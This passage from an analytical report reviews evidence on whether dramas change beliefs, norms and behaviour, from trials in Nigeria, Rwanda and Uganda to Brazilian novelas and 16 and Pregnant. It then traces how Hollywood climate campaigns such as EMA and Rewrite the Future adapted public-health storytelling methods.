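The researchers also examined why the drama worked. They told some viewers what other young people thought about the issues in the story, and let some bring friends. If *Shuga* worked mainly by changing social norms, both additions should have made it more effective. Neither made a clear difference, so the researchers concluded that viewers had mostly responded to the information. Viewers who felt more involved in the story changed more, as the theory of transportation predicts, but involvement was not randomly assigned, and people who were already worried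 about HIV may have found the story more gripping.

The researchers organised the screenings, so the trial shows how *Shuga* affects people who watch it but not how many people would have chosen to watch.

### Norms without beliefs in Rwanda

A drama in Rwanda seemed to have the opposite effect, changing norms but not beliefs. *Musekeweya* ("New Dawn") is a radio soap that the charity LaBenevolencija launched ten years after the 1994 genocide to promote reconciliation. It follows two fictional communities that stand for Hutu and Tutsi, because censors would not have allowed direct mention of ethnicity. One community prospers with government favour, and the other attacks it. A boy and a girl from opposite sides fall in love and start a youth coalition for peace.

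In *Reducing Intergroup Prejudice and Conflict Using the Media*, Paluck matched 12 communities in pairs and randomly assigned one of each pair to hear *Musekeweya* and the other to hear a soap opera about health. Forty adults took part in each community, 480 in all. Every month for a year, research assistants visited, played four 20-minute episodes on a portable stereo and provided drinks.

At the end of the year, the two groups held similar beliefs on most of the points *Musekeweya* tried to teach. Its listeners were no more likely to think that violence builds up gradually or that bystanders share responsibility for it. They were slightly less likely to think that people can recover from trauma, the opposite of the lesson. Paluck suggests that people resist a message about events they have lived through. One participant said of the genocide that "it fell upon us like a sudden rain", so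 a soap opera was unlikely to persuade him that the violence had built up gradually.

Answers to questions about how people should behave did change. *Musekeweya* listeners were more likely to say that people should speak up when they disagree and talk about painful experiences, and less likely to tell their children to marry within their own group. For someone with a 50 per cent chance of giving that advice, listening lowered the chance to about 40 per cent.

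Paluck classes these answers as perceptions of social norms, but some look more like personal opinions about right and wrong. A listener can reject the idea that people should keep quiet when they disagree, for instance, without having any view of what other Rwandans think. Responses to "There is mistrust in my community", the item that most plainly described other people, didn't change. A more cautious reading is that the drama changed listeners' views of what people ought to do more than their understanding of violence and trauma.

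The study also tested behaviour. At the farewell party, the researchers gave each community a stereo and a set of tapes and quietly recorded how people decided to share them. In the health groups, someone would usually propose handing everything to the local official, and the rest agreed. In the *Musekeweya* groups, somebody often objected and suggested that the group look after the stereo itself. Paluck counted seven dissenting proposals and seven remarks about the group's ability to cooperate across the six *Musekeweya* communities, compared with one of each across the six health communities. These numbers are small, but the participants thought the research was over and were deciding what to do with something valuable.

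All the participants had also listened in groups, crying out and trading proverbs as the episodes played. Paluck says the effect of the programme can't be separated from the effect of hearing it in a group, where listeners also learned how their neighbours reacted. An American watching alone learns much less about how others react.

### A film about speaking up in Uganda

In a 2015 pilot in Uganda, a team tried to change beliefs directly with videos presenting violence against women as illegal and wrong. Two months later, viewers' opinions were no different. The team then made new videos about a narrower problem. Many villagers already disapproved of serious violence but kept quiet about it, partly because they expected their neighbours to call them gossips.

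Green, Wilke and Cooper (2020), in *Countering Violence Against Women by Encouraging Disclosure*, tested the new videos in 112 villages. Each village got a free festival of six Hollywood films, one a week, including *Slumdog Millionaire* and *Creed*. In 48 villages chosen at random, the intermissions included three dramas in Luganda, the local language, each four and a half to eight minutes long. In the first two, a woman's neighbour, parents and daughter know that her husband beats her but say nothing, and she dies. In the third, a woman in another village tells her parents, who bring in the local women's counsellor, and the couple's relationship improves. A closing voiceover asks viewers to speak out, much like one of Sabido's epilogues.

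Interviewers returned two and eight months after the festival to conduct what they said was an unrelated opinion poll. The table shows the main results for people who attended at least one screening.

| Outcome | Control villages | Difference in villages that saw the dramas |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that a husband may have good reason to hit his wife | widespread | no clear change |
| Women willing to report a cousin's beating, average of four options, after two months | 39% | up 9 points |
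| The same, after eight months | 36% | up 13 points |
| Men willing to report, after eight months | 40% | up 4 points, borderline |
| Women who expected a scolding for gossip if they reported | 63% | down 11 points |

The women's greater willingness to report is impressive after less than half an hour of drama, especially because it lasted eight months. They were also more willing to report to the police, who didn't appear in the videos. But the question was about an imaginary cousin, and a woman who says she would go to the police may not do so.

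The evidence on violence itself is less certain. In control villages, 21 per cent of women said that a woman in their household had suffered violence in the previous six months. The figure was five percentage points lower where the dramas had played, and the researchers estimate that the campaign protected about 300 households, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 52 to 534. But they hadn't included this measure in their preregistered plan, and researchers with several measures to choose from can find one that changed by chance. The number of incidents, which was in the plan, also fell, but not by enough to rule out chance. Reports from village health volunteers and villagers' estimates for their whole community showed no effect. Green and colleagues say that the result could be a fluke and that someone should repeat the study.

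Videos that encourage women to speak about violence should, if anything, make them more willing to tell an interviewer about it. That would raise the reported figure, so the drop is more likely to reflect a real fall in violence.

### Brazilian soap operas and the birth rate

*Soap Operas and Fertility* (La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea, 2008) examined 115 novelas broadcast by the Brazilian television network Rede Globo from 1965 to 1999. Of the main female characters aged 50 or under, 72 per cent had no children and 21 per cent had one, while Brazilian women had nearly six on average in 1970. Globo's evening novelas came to draw 60 to 80 million viewers, but nobody intended them to lower the birth rate. The military government, which backed Globo, wanted people to settle remote borderlands and for a time even banned advertisements for contraceptives.

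Globo's signal reached different parts of the country in different years, so the researchers could compare births in areas that had it with births in areas that did not yet have it. When the signal arrived, a woman's chance of giving birth in a given year fell by 0.5 percentage points, or 5 per cent of the average, according to the published version quoted in Conversable Economist's *Brazilian Soap Operas and Fertility Rates* (2012). That is one fewer birth a year for every 200 women. The drop is about as large as the effect of 1.6 more years of schooling, and it accounts for about 7 per cent of the country's fall in fertility.

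La Ferrara and colleagues tested whether Globo had gone first to places where families were already shrinking. They found that births fell only after Globo arrived. Globo's presence in a neighbouring area made no difference, as it might have if the signal were following a regional trend. Governments also handed out broadcasting licences largely as political favours, which makes it less likely that Globo expanded first into areas where births were already falling.

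It is harder to prove that the novelas, rather than television in general, caused the fall, but several findings suggest they did. In areas with the signal, the 20 most popular baby names had a 33 per cent chance of including the name of a character from that year's novelas, against 8.5 per cent elsewhere. The effect on births was strongest among women close in age to the heroines. When a rival network, SBT, arrived with programmes imported from Mexico and the United States, births didn't fall significantly. The researchers note that Brazilians didn't generally see those imports as true to their own lives. SBT's effect may also have been smaller if many of its viewers had already been watching Globo for years.

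The Brazilian result suggests that drama can change behaviour by showing a way of life as normal, without teaching a lesson. But this took a near-monopoly and decades of nightly exposure, and other causes still accounted for over 90 per cent of the fall in fertility. That makes it harder to believe that Sabido's serials caused most of Mexico's decline.

### The dispute over *16 and Pregnant*

The MTV reality series *16 and Pregnant*, which began in 2009, followed teenagers through pregnancy and the exhausting months after it. The economists Melissa Kearney and Phillip Levine first estimated that the show and its spin-off had cut teenage births by 5.7 per cent, about a third of the overall decline in the following year and a half (announced in Wellesley College's *Teen Mom Study*). The later version, *Media Influences on Social Outcomes*, lowered the estimate to 4.3 per cent, or 24 per cent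 of the decline. Kearney and Levine also found that the show increased searches and tweets about birth control and abortion.

MTV broadcast *16 and Pregnant* everywhere at once, so no region could serve as a control. Kearney and Levine instead compared areas by how many young people watched MTV before 2009. More young people would presumably see the new show where the channel was already popular, so its effect on births should be larger there. They didn't rely on local viewing of the show itself because that might depend on how worried people were about teenage pregnancy.

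This method works only if births in the two kinds of town would have followed parallel trends without the show. If teenage births were already falling faster in towns that watched a lot of MTV, perhaps because more of their teenagers were going to college, researchers could mistake that existing trend for an effect of the show. To check, they can run a placebo test, which repeats the calculation for a period before the show existed and should find no effect.

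Jaeger, Joyce and Kaestner (2020), in *A Cautionary Tale of Evaluating Identifying Assumptions*, ran such tests over a longer period and found an "effect" long before *16 and Pregnant* aired. The 4.3 per cent may therefore reflect something other than the show's influence, though this doesn't prove that the show had no influence on births. Kearney and Levine defended their study in a reply, *Does Reality TV Induce Real Effects?* (2016).

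Two other economists, Ariella Kahn-Lang and Kevin Lang, used the dispute to argue more generally that anyone comparing trends in two groups should explain why the groups differed to begin with and why that difference wouldn't also affect the trends. Parallel trends in the past are encouraging but don't guarantee that the trends will stay parallel.

Kearney and Levine's disputed study had a far better design than a simple before-and-after comparison. If even their result is in doubt, a year-on-year rise like the one in Mexican literacy enrolment is very weak evidence by itself. The drunk-driving figures can at least be compared with those for other crashes, but the improvement had begun before Harvard's campaign. The evidence from Brazil's novelas is stronger because the researchers checked whether the effect appeared before the signal arrived and found that it didn't.

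### What the reviews add

A review by Suruchi Sood and colleagues (2017) covered 126 published evaluations of entertainment-education. Evaluators reported large changes in behaviour or social conditions in 18.3 per cent of them and intermediate changes in 61.1 per cent. In the other 26, they presumably found little or no change.

The count reflects what evaluators publish more than how well drama works. It gives a survey of fans the same weight as a randomised trial, and charities have little reason to write up serials that fail. Sood also helped to evaluate *Twende na Wakati*, which shows how small the field is but is no reason to distrust her count.

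A meta-analysis improves on this by combining the sizes of the effects, not just counting successes. Victor Orozco-Olvera, who had worked on the *Shuga* trial, and colleagues (2019) did one for dramas that encourage young people to have safer sex. They found a medium-sized effect on knowledge and small effects on behaviour, including the number of sexual partners and testing for infections. By the usual convention, a medium effect means the average viewer would score higher than about 69 per cent of the comparison group, and a small effect means about 58 per cent. With no effect, the figure would be 50 per cent.

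Small effects can still be worth paying for when millions of people watch, and drama may work better than the alternatives. Green and colleagues point to African radio campaigns without drama, on handwashing and on contacting public officials, that had little apparent effect. They add that in the few trials directly comparing a story with a plain informational video, the story tended to change behaviour more.

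### Effects on knowledge, norms, behaviour and politics

The studies don't agree on which kind of change comes first.

| Drama | Knowledge or beliefs | Norms | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Twende na Wakati* | people wanted fewer children | greater approval of family planning | more contraception, mostly by people's own account |
| *MTV Shuga* | better knowledge of HIV | extra information about peers made no clear difference | twice as many tested for HIV; less chlamydia among women |
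| *Musekeweya* | almost no change | more support for dissent and intermarriage | more open debate over the stereo |
| Ugandan videos | no change in views on violence | less fear of being called a gossip | less violence on one measure, no effect on others |
| Brazilian novelas | not measured | not measured | births down 5% |
| *16 and Pregnant* | more searches about contraception | not measured | teenage births down 4.3%, disputed |

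Knowledge seems to change most easily when viewers lack a fact and have no reason to resist it. A young Nigerian who doesn't know where to get an HIV test can learn that from a character. The Rwandan and Ugandan dramas did little to change what people already believed. Rwandans had firm views about what causes massacres, and many Ugandans had grown up with the idea that a husband may discipline his wife.

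Both dramas were better at changing views about what people should do or how the neighbours would react. Green and colleagues suggest that such expectations are easier to change because they are guesses about other people. A woman who has never reported a beating doesn't know what her neighbours would say, and a story can give her a reason to revise her guess. Lines about designated drivers may have worked similarly, though Harvard never ran a trial. The researchers in Uganda were also building on existing agreement, since 86 per cent of people in control villages already thought that others should step in if a man beat his wife every evening.

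However, the *Shuga* trial tested norms directly and found that they added little, so norms don't seem to be the general reason the method works. The kind of message that works probably depends on what keeps people from changing their behavior, and a campaign has to find that out before writing a script.

There is very little evidence on political views. None of these studies measured whether a drama changed support for a law, a party or a government policy. The closest finding is that *Musekeweya* listeners were willing to argue with a proposal to defer to the local official. In a Nigerian trial cited by Green and colleagues, a feature film that encouraged viewers to report corruption also led them to report hundreds of cases. Both results concern how citizens deal with authority, but reporting a bribe to an existing service is very different from forming an opinion on arms control. For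 a drama about policy, the best evidence is still the *Madam Secretary* survey, which reported a gain only in knowledge.

None of these six studies tested a single line of dialogue, or one episode of an American drama, against a proper comparison group, which is an even larger gap for anyone who hopes to work through Hollywood. The only American programme among them was *16 and Pregnant*, a whole series about teenage pregnancy. The Ugandan videos come closest in length, but their audience was villagers who had few other screens and watched together. The nearest thing to a trial of a single American episode is Cohen's small experiment with *Numb3rs*, which found no gain in support for organ donation.

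## How climate campaigns took over these methods

Environmental campaigners went to Hollywood before almost any of these studies existed. When the Environmental Media Association (EMA) held its first formal meeting at Norman Lear's home in April 1989, designated drivers had been appearing in television scripts for only a few months. The founders could see that studios and writers had agreed to help, but nobody could have known yet whether the scripts were saving lives.

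### The Environmental Media Association and recycling

The best evidence that EMA followed Harvard is *An Awards Show With a Social Conscience* (1991), a Los Angeles Times article about EMA's first awards. It traces the idea of influencing writers on social issues to Jay Winsten's Harvard project and describes EMA as the next group to try it. This is the reporter's account, and the article quotes no founder crediting Winsten. The newspaper's report of the 1989 meeting doesn't mention him and says that several executives' wives apparently had the idea at lunch. But the founders almost certainly knew about Harvard's campaign, because EMA's early supporters included the chairman of Disney, the president of Warner Bros. and the head of entertainment at NBC, and all three companies were already taking part in it.

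EMA's requests were vaguer than Harvard's. Its staff of four asked writers, directors and producers for an hour of their time and brought along an expert on a subject such as toxic waste or polluted oceans. They didn't suggest plots, but they offered to check facts if a writer later took up an environmental theme, and they put together a library for the purpose. They were offering this kind of consultation several years before the CDC set up its unit for screenwriters. By June 1991 they had met people from 42 television programmes. Some disliked the idea of "social propagandists" influencing their shows, but the Los Angeles Times reported that the hardest part of the job for EMA's president, Andy Spahn, was scheduling the meetings.

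EMA also had the support of the television networks. In June 1990 the heads of ABC, CBS, NBC and Fox hosted a breakfast with EMA and urged the industry to keep using environmental themes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *TV & VIDEO* (1990). After that, writers could be fairly sure that network executives would not object to a scene about household rubbish.

Recycling suited television particularly well. The Los Angeles Times' *Planet Hollywood* observed that by early 1992 a character who drank a can of soda was likely to toss the empty into a recycling bin. The gesture takes two seconds and needs no dialogue, and any viewer with a bin can copy it. Like a scene in which a guest turns down a drink because he is driving, it shows people treating a new habit as normal. But it does much less about the problem than staying sober, which removes most of the danger from that evening's drive. One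 recycled can makes no noticeable difference to a landfill and does nothing for the ozone layer, which Lear had talked about at the launch.

It is also hard to tell whether television made people recycle. The Los Angeles Times column *A Solid Foundation* (1991) reports that the number of curbside recycling programmes had grown by 90 per cent and credits Earth Day 1990. A household has good reason to sort its cans once the city starts collecting them, whatever it watches on television. The collections may also have made the recycling scenes more useful, since viewers could now do what the characters did. Separating these effects would have required at least comparing towns with and without collections.

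The early evidence of EMA's success was about the programmes being made, not their effect on viewers. EMA expected at most 50 entries for its ten awards and received 110. But producers who had never met Spahn could presumably enter too, and the Los Angeles Times called any count of the programmes due to EMA "probably speculative".

The placements were still small after EMA's first ten years. E Magazine's *Subliminal Messages* found a carton of recycled copier paper on the nurses' station in *ER* and a reusable glass milk bottle in *Friends*. In *Law & Order*, a detective asked his lieutenant to guess what some blue fleece from a crime scene was made of, and she answered recycled plastic bottles. The dialogue draws attention to the fleece, but many viewers won't notice a carton of paper, and those who do haven't seen a character choose it.

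EMA has since put much of its effort into how productions operate. Its Green Seal for sustainable production, which turned 20 in 2024, has gone to *The Bear* and *House of the Dragon*, according to EMA's *Historical Timeline*. The seal can reduce waste on set, but audiences don't see it. EMA also awards seals to hospitality and other businesses, and still holds an annual awards event.

### Climate change at Hollywood, Health & Society

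The public health origins of climate campaigns are easiest to show at Hollywood, Health & Society, where the same staff applied the same methods to climate change. When Sandra de Castro Buffington told Grist about her mandate from the CDC, she had a climate change panel planned at the Writers Guild and wanted a team to work only on the subject. When her interviewer suggested that climate change seemed abstract and distant compared with health, she said writers should focus on individuals, such as the head of state who was travelling the world looking for somewhere to move his country. She predicted that climate storylines would catch on as health storylines had, once they gained momentum.

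The programme began its climate initiative in 2011. Lear and his wife, Lyn, held salons at their home, where senior people from the industry met the climate scientist James Hansen, the campaigner Bill McKibben and Ban Ki-moon, the UN secretary-general. Writers also went to Santa Cruz Island, off the Californian coast, to learn about climate research. Inviting McKibben was somewhat at odds with the programme's claim to push no point of view, since he leads protests as well as explaining the science. His involvement may have made little difference, because the networks were the main obstacle.

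Folb and Rosenthal write that the networks resisted even brief mentions of climate change. Nobody told them why, but they suspect executives feared dividing their audiences and upsetting advertisers. Twenty years earlier, the heads of the same networks had hosted EMA's breakfast. Recycling had offended few viewers, but by the 2010s Americans' views on climate change depended heavily on their politics.

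Some showrunners had enough influence to get a climate story on air, though not always intact. In "Face the Nation", an episode of *Madam Secretary*, an intern briefs the secretary of state on oil extraction in the Amazon while a nurse draws her blood. The intern feels sick and runs out of the room. Later the secretary shouts at the Chinese ambassador that cutting down the rainforest will overheat the planet, then faints from what turns out to be post-traumatic stress. Folb and Rosenthal think the comedy weakened the first scene and the fainting weakened the second.

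The programme's staff encouraged a 2014 episode of *Doc McStuffins*, a cartoon for small children, that was more direct. In it, a wise owl explains that as the earth gets warmer, "big storms get bigger and bigger". The network contested the line but let it stay. Adult dramas usually left out this connection between warming and storms. When the programme monitored prime-time television from 2012 to 2018, it found plenty of hurricanes, blizzards and wildfires but very little talk of climate change. It also found solar panels, recycling bins and reusable water bottles, the kind of props EMA had promoted, but characters seldom said what they were for.

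Characters who did talk about the environment were sometimes meant to be laughed at. In the *Modern Family* episode "Under Pressure", a neighbour, Asher, complains about the air conditioning. When told that someone in the house "runs a little hot", he replies, "Not as hot as our planet." Like Charlie in the Dutch soap opera, he is so insufferable that his advice is easy to dismiss.

Folb and Rosenthal found no measurable increase in the number of climate storylines as the outreach went on, although they had the impression that some shows were giving the subject more weight. Their best example is "The New Normal", a 2019 episode of *Madam Secretary* that 8.2 million people watched. A record typhoon heads for a small island nation, and the secretary of state has to persuade its president to evacuate everyone permanently. The episode makes clear that warming will make such storms normal and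 that governments ignored the warnings. But presidents and ministers make all the important decisions, so viewers don't see anyone whose actions they could copy.

Nobody knows how these scenes affected viewers. Folb and Rosenthal write that they "never studied the impact" of a climate storyline that the programme had helped with. The programme knew how to study impact, since it had tracked calls to the AIDS hotline and surveyed viewers about organ donation. But it had few climate stories to study and no climate hotline whose calls it could count.

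The Norman Lear Center has since studied *Extrapolations*, an Apple TV+ series about life on a much hotter planet. The center's *Climate Change & Storytelling* reports that viewers felt the series had shaped their knowledge and attitudes, and that some were inspired to act. Viewers' self-reports are weak evidence of a show's effect, and many of these viewers probably cared about the climate already.

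The programme was still offering writers free access to climate experts in 2026. In April its director, Kate Folb, appeared with a psychologist and a doctor at the Television Academy's *Climate Change is Bad for Your Health* (2026). Some of the recent work is about plastic. In June 2023 the staff and an advocacy group, the Plastic Pollution Coalition, took writers on a bus tour of polluted sites in Los Angeles, according to Hollywood, Health & Society's *Climate Crisis*. The Lear Center also counted single-use plastic items in popular shows and found an average of 28 per episode. A prop master can make changes like replacing a plastic cup with a washable one in an afternoon, so in this respect the programme has returned to EMA's approach.

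### From panels to script memos at Rewrite the Future

Rewrite the Future is the most open about borrowing its methods from public health. It belongs to the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group. The actor Robert Redford, who had endorsed EMA and given the main speech at its first awards, was a long-serving NRDC trustee. In the mid-2000s he encouraged the group to learn visual storytelling, and it began making documentaries. *Sonic Sea*, about noise in the oceans, won two Emmys. The films helped with narrow aims such as rules for quieter ships, but documentaries draw small audiences, often of people already interested in the subject. In January 2020 NRDC launched Rewrite the Future at the Sundance Film Festival to work on drama and comedy instead.

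The programme's staff cite fifty years of research on entertainment-education, including health stories on *ER* and *Grey's Anatomy*, and the 2017 Harvard case study of the designated driver. They reason that if stories changed attitudes to health, they might also change attitudes to climate, perhaps faster than anything else could. But these precedents are very different from a climate scene in an American drama. Much of the health research is about long serials that promoted a particular act, often with a clinic nearby, and the Harvard figures can't show how much of the fall in deaths was due to television.

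Even so, the designated driver has become a standard precedent, and Good Energy, another climate consultancy, also cites it. In *Get Smart and Lead for a Sustainable Future* (2024), the Directors Guild of America told its members that storylines from *Cheers* had made the practice widespread, and invited them to a training session with Rewrite the Future. This credits one sitcom with the effect of a campaign that ran across all the big networks.

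At Harvard, Winsten could rely on people's existing approval of designated drivers, but Rewrite the Future has to persuade viewers that success is possible before it can ask them to help. The surveys its staff used found that more than 70 per cent of Americans believed the climate was changing, but only 19 per cent thought people could solve the problem. Staff call this difference the "hope gap" and worry that frightened people with nothing to do will give up. They therefore encourage stories in which characters cope and find solutions, and discourage more stories about a ruined future.

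Staff approach the industry in stages, starting with public panels where writers who have already used climate themes explain how they did it. Hollywood, Health & Society co-hosted one of the earliest panels, in 2019, so the two programmes were in direct contact from the start. The speakers included a writer from *It's Always Sunny in Philadelphia*, which had used a heat wave as material for comedy. Alex Maggio of *Madam Secretary* said he had struggled to find conservative characters for a climate story until he came across a real Christian activist whose father was an evangelical preacher.

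People who liked the panels then invited the staff to give private talks at studios, agencies and production companies. The basic talk covers theories of how stories persuade, then ways to bring climate into a story through a character's job, home town or fears. It ends with the business case, which is that many young viewers worry about the climate and rival studios are already acting. Staff spend more time on the stories with writers and more on the business case with executives. They make clear that they are experts on climate and that storytelling is the writers' job. This approach leads to an invitation to the third stage, which is work on a particular script.

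One of these consultations began with a funder who wanted to reach Americans on the centre-right. Staff obtained viewing figures through a funder, a talent agency and a university, and found that this audience watched a lot of dramas about emergency crews, hospitals and the law. They already knew a writer on one of the most popular of these shows. After interviewing seven NRDC specialists, they sent him a 4,500-word memo of true stories that suited the show's setting. He liked it and pitched one of the stories to the showrunner, but at last report it had got no further.

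With this memo, the staff went beyond consulting on a writer's questions. They chose the audience first and then supplied the plots, which is closer to Harvard's campaign. But Harvard's message was one line that fitted any party scene, while the 4,500-word memo contained many messages, with particular attention to environmental racism. A producer following Sabido's method would have tested that theme on centre-right viewers before the writing began, and might have kept it or chosen another.

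The staff usually have to settle for a subplot or a line of dialogue in shows already on the air. They can hope for more from projects in development, but many of those never get made. They also run a fellowship for screenwriters, which had over 240 applicants in 2021, its first year, and more than 500 for 2025, according to NRDC. Each year three writers receive $20,000 and a mentor. One of the 2025 scripts is about a town in Georgia whose last insurance company leaves after a hurricane. Another follows a climate scientist who doubts that she should have children and a musician who longs for them. The sixth round opened in August 2026, according to Cleveland Film's *Industry Opportunities* (2026). Studios and agencies may look at the finished scripts, but the fellowship promises nothing beyond that.

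### A heat wave on *Grey's Anatomy*

The programme's best-documented success is a two-part *Grey's Anatomy* story that finished in March 2025. The Los Angeles Times' *America is moving backward on climate. Here's how Hollywood can help* (2025) describes how it came about. The hospital drama had ended its previous season with a huge wildfire, and its writers were looking for another climate story. One of them told Adam Umhoefer, an executive at the talent agency CAA's foundation and co-founder of Green Screen, which links people in the industry with environmental experts. He put the writers in touch with NRDC. The newspaper suggests that the story might not have happened without him. But the writers already wanted a climate story, so the experts may have done more to improve it than to bring it about.

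In the episodes, extreme heat overwhelms a Seattle hospital, which runs out of ice and turns patients away. Two doctors go out to buy more ice and walk into a robbery. Characters mention cooling centres several times, and a surgeon says near the end that the hospital needs an emergency plan for heat. Viewers learn what heat does to the body and where people can go to cool down. This is closer to a health storyline than to most climate stories, with the advantage that viewers can use the advice the next summer.

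Rare, a conservation charity with its own entertainment lab, tested the effect on 3,600 people. It showed some the first heat episode and others an unrelated episode. In June 2025, before the study was complete, Rare's behavioural scientist Anirudh Tiwathia said that the first group was more concerned and better informed about extreme heat afterwards. A later summary, albert's *Grey's Anatomy (2024)*, adds that this group was more likely to support spending on hospitals and public cooling centres. If Rare assigned people to the two groups randomly, this is much better evidence than the usual survey of fans, and it suggests that one episode of an American drama can change opinions on a policy.

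The summary doesn't give the sizes of these effects, however, so they could be large or barely detectable. Also, a cooling centre helps people live with heat but doesn't reduce the emissions behind it, so someone who rejects climate science altogether could support one. In 2025 Rare was still checking whether the effects lasted several weeks. Rare, Green Screen and Rewrite the Future presented the results at the Television Academy's *From Script to Significance* (2026). By April 2026 its publicity said that viewers remembered life-saving actions "long after watching". All three groups want studios to make more such episodes, so it would help to see the figures.

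The campaign around the episodes also brought back the epilogue in a new form. Action for the Climate Emergency, an advocacy group, paid social media influencers to make 21 videos connected with the show. Rare showed one of these to some of its viewers after the episode, expecting them to learn more. Sabido and the Indian producers of *Hum Log* could show a closing message to everyone who had watched. But an influencer's video reaches the influencer's followers, who may never have seen *Grey's Anatomy*, and misses most people who have.

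*The Pitt*, another hospital drama, took a quieter approach. In its second season, set during a July heat wave in Pittsburgh, one doctor sets up a cooling room and another packs an overheated boy in a body bag full of ice, but nobody blames climate change. In the Environmental Media Association's *The Pitt’s Cold Approach to a Warming Planet*, Molly McGinnis, a public health student, compares this to doctors who warn parents about hot summers without saying "climate change", to avoid a political argument. This approach may well keep sceptical viewers watching, but they could learn how to treat heatstroke without ever connecting it with the climate.

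Hollywood, Health & Society had been advising *The Pitt* since late 2023, but its staff may not have suggested the heat scenes. For *Life and Death in The Pitt*, the Norman Lear Center surveyed 1,409 HBO Max viewers about the first season's stories on organ donation and end-of-life care. The center still does less measurement of climate stories than of health stories.

Hollywood executives may become more cautious about climate stories. The Los Angeles Times doubted in 2025 that they would want many while Donald Trump was president, because he had threatened or sued several media companies. One was Disney, which owns the network that shows *Grey's Anatomy*. The people who make the series said they had no plans to back down.

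### Radio serials in Rwanda, Belize and India

Outside the United States, some environmental campaigns used Sabido's method almost unchanged. Population Media Center made the Rwandan radio serial *Umurage Urukwiye* ("Rwanda's Brighter Future") to encourage people to protect wildlife habitats and plant trees. It ran for 312 episodes from July 2007 to August 2009. Its characters planted seedlings to save their farmland while a government reforestation programme was asking real farmers to do the same. Listeners heard an ordinary community start planting trees, and they could buy seedlings to plant themselves.

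An independent evaluation found that the serial had motivated 11 per cent of people who bought seedlings during the broadcasts. This figure is more useful than a survey of intentions because everyone counted had already bought a seedling. However, it relies on buyers' own explanations, and somebody who enjoyed the serial might have bought a seedling anyway because of the government's programme. Still, crediting the serial with this small share of purchases is far more believable than crediting it with an entire national trend.

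In Belize, the drama *Punta Fuego* ("Fire Point") dealt with overfishing and the effects of climate change on fishing communities. PCI Media, the successor to the organisation that took Sabido to India, combined it with call-in shows, theatre and community meetings. Evaluators reported significant gains in knowledge of the fishing rules and of the benefits of marine protected areas. Fishermen said they liked the drama because it was about them and issues they considered important. As with the Vietnamese rice farmers, nobody can say how much of the gain came from the drama and how much from the accompanying activities.

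India had an environmental serial much earlier. *Yeh Kahan Aa Gaye Hum* ran for 52 episodes in 1998, each ending with a 30-to-60-second epilogue delivered by a popular actress, and it led the villagers of Lutsaan to plant trees together. A later radio programme in Uttar Pradesh, *Ek Zindagi Aisi Bhi* ("A Life We Aspire For"), included air pollution in its story and presented electric rickshaws and solar panels as remedies. It also reportedly inspired villagers to demand policy changes. That would be a rare case of a drama leading to political action, but the report doesn't give the number of villagers or the outcome of their demands.

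These producers had an easier subject than their American counterparts in one respect. A farmer who plants trees protects her own soil, and a fishing village that stays out of a closed area may catch more later. Driving less won't give an American a cooler summer, so a writer can't honestly show the character getting the reward that Sabido's plots require.

### What Hollywood kept and what it dropped

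| Health model | Climate work | Kept | Dropped or weakened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabido's serials | Serials in Rwanda, Belize and India | Long stories, characters to copy, ties to local action, evaluation | Little |
| Sabido's serials | American outreach | The theory that absorbed viewers learn from characters | The serial itself, the step-by-step change, research on viewers before writing |
| Harvard's designated driver | EMA | Access through top executives, small acts on screen | One agreed message, polls and behaviour to track |
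| Hollywood, Health & Society's health stories | Its own climate initiative | Free experts, field trips, panels, writers' control | A service to call, studies of viewers |
| All three | Rewrite the Future | The research as an argument, consultation, some placement | A single act, a regular epilogue |

The serial was the most expensive part of the method to keep. Buffington told Grist that health agencies that pay for their own programmes control them from beginning to end but never have enough money to keep them going. Consulting on existing shows costs a few salaries and reaches the millions of people who already watch them. But by switching to consulting, campaigners gave up the transitional character, who needs weeks of failure before she changes, because a guest character in a single episode of a hospital drama can have one change of heart at most.

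The climate campaigns dropped Harvard's single message, which would have been easier to keep, for a good reason: no one habit would do as much for the climate as a sober driver does for a car full of drinkers. Rewrite the Future suggests that characters might waste less food, ride bicycles, drive electric cars or install solar panels. Harvard repeated one idea for four seasons and had a phrase for it, "designated driver." If campaigners divide fewer scenes among a dozen ideas, viewers will seldom see any one of them often enough to think that everybody does it.

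Without the hotline and the surveys, campaigners could also no longer find out which scenes worked. The main exception is Rare's experiment, which came about 36 years after EMA's first meeting.

A few people have tried to bring the serial back. In 2020, when North America and Europe had no long-running entertainment-education drama about the climate, Emily Coren and Debra Safer proposed one for the United States. In *Storytelling to Accelerate Climate Solutions*, Coren describes a television prototype called *Rhythm and Glue*. It draws on observational learning and tries to strengthen viewers' belief that they and their communities can act. Its role models are people who already deal with climate problems unusually well, so the writers don't have to invent solutions that might be unrealistic. Coren adapted the method for small budgets and an audience scattered across many channels, two problems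 Sabido didn't have at Televisa.

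## The conditions behind the successes

Climate campaigners had Norman Lear's help, free experts and plenty of willing writers, but for years they got very little about global warming onto network television. Harvard got the idea of the designated driver into more than 160 programmes in four seasons. Much of the difference must lie in the subject, so anyone hoping to put a new one on television needs to know what made the earlier ones suitable. The people who ran the best-known campaigns have offered explanations.

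### What the practitioners say

Harvard gives ten reasons for the success of the designated-driver campaign. HuffPost published the list for the campaign's 21st anniversary, and a slightly different version is on the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's website. Three reasons concern the message, which was narrow and specific, asked for only a modest change, and praised sober drivers instead of scolding drunk ones. Two concern the timing. Nearly everyone agreed that drunk driving was a problem, and no industry opposed the campaign. Mothers Against Drunk Driving had also prepared the public, but news coverage had since faded and the movement needed a new idea.

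The other five reasons are about Hollywood. Writers had to add only a line or two. Many of them had teenage children at risk on the roads, or an alcoholic friend or relative. Grant Tinker vouched for the campaign and recruited well-connected colleagues to an advisory board. Harvard's own staff spent 25 working weeks meeting people one at a time, rather than using a public relations agency. Afterwards they kept reminding everyone they had met.

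Half the list therefore explains how the line got into scripts, not why viewers acted on it. The ten reasons don't include the donated airtime. The two versions also differ about the drinks industry. In the HuffPost version, the industry "supported the effort". The website version mentions only that no economic interests were opposed, and its list of supporters leaves out brewers and distillers. The HuffPost wording is more useful to anyone hoping to copy the campaign, because an industry's active help is a much bigger advantage than its lack of opposition.

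Sabido puts more weight on what exists before production starts. He writes that "an efficient infrastructure to solve the problems must exist", and he thinks his model works only in close collaboration with private business and the government that provides the services. He also wants everyone with a stake in the subject to accept the serial's central value. Taken literally, that requirement would rule out most subjects that divide a country, though he did make serials about family planning.

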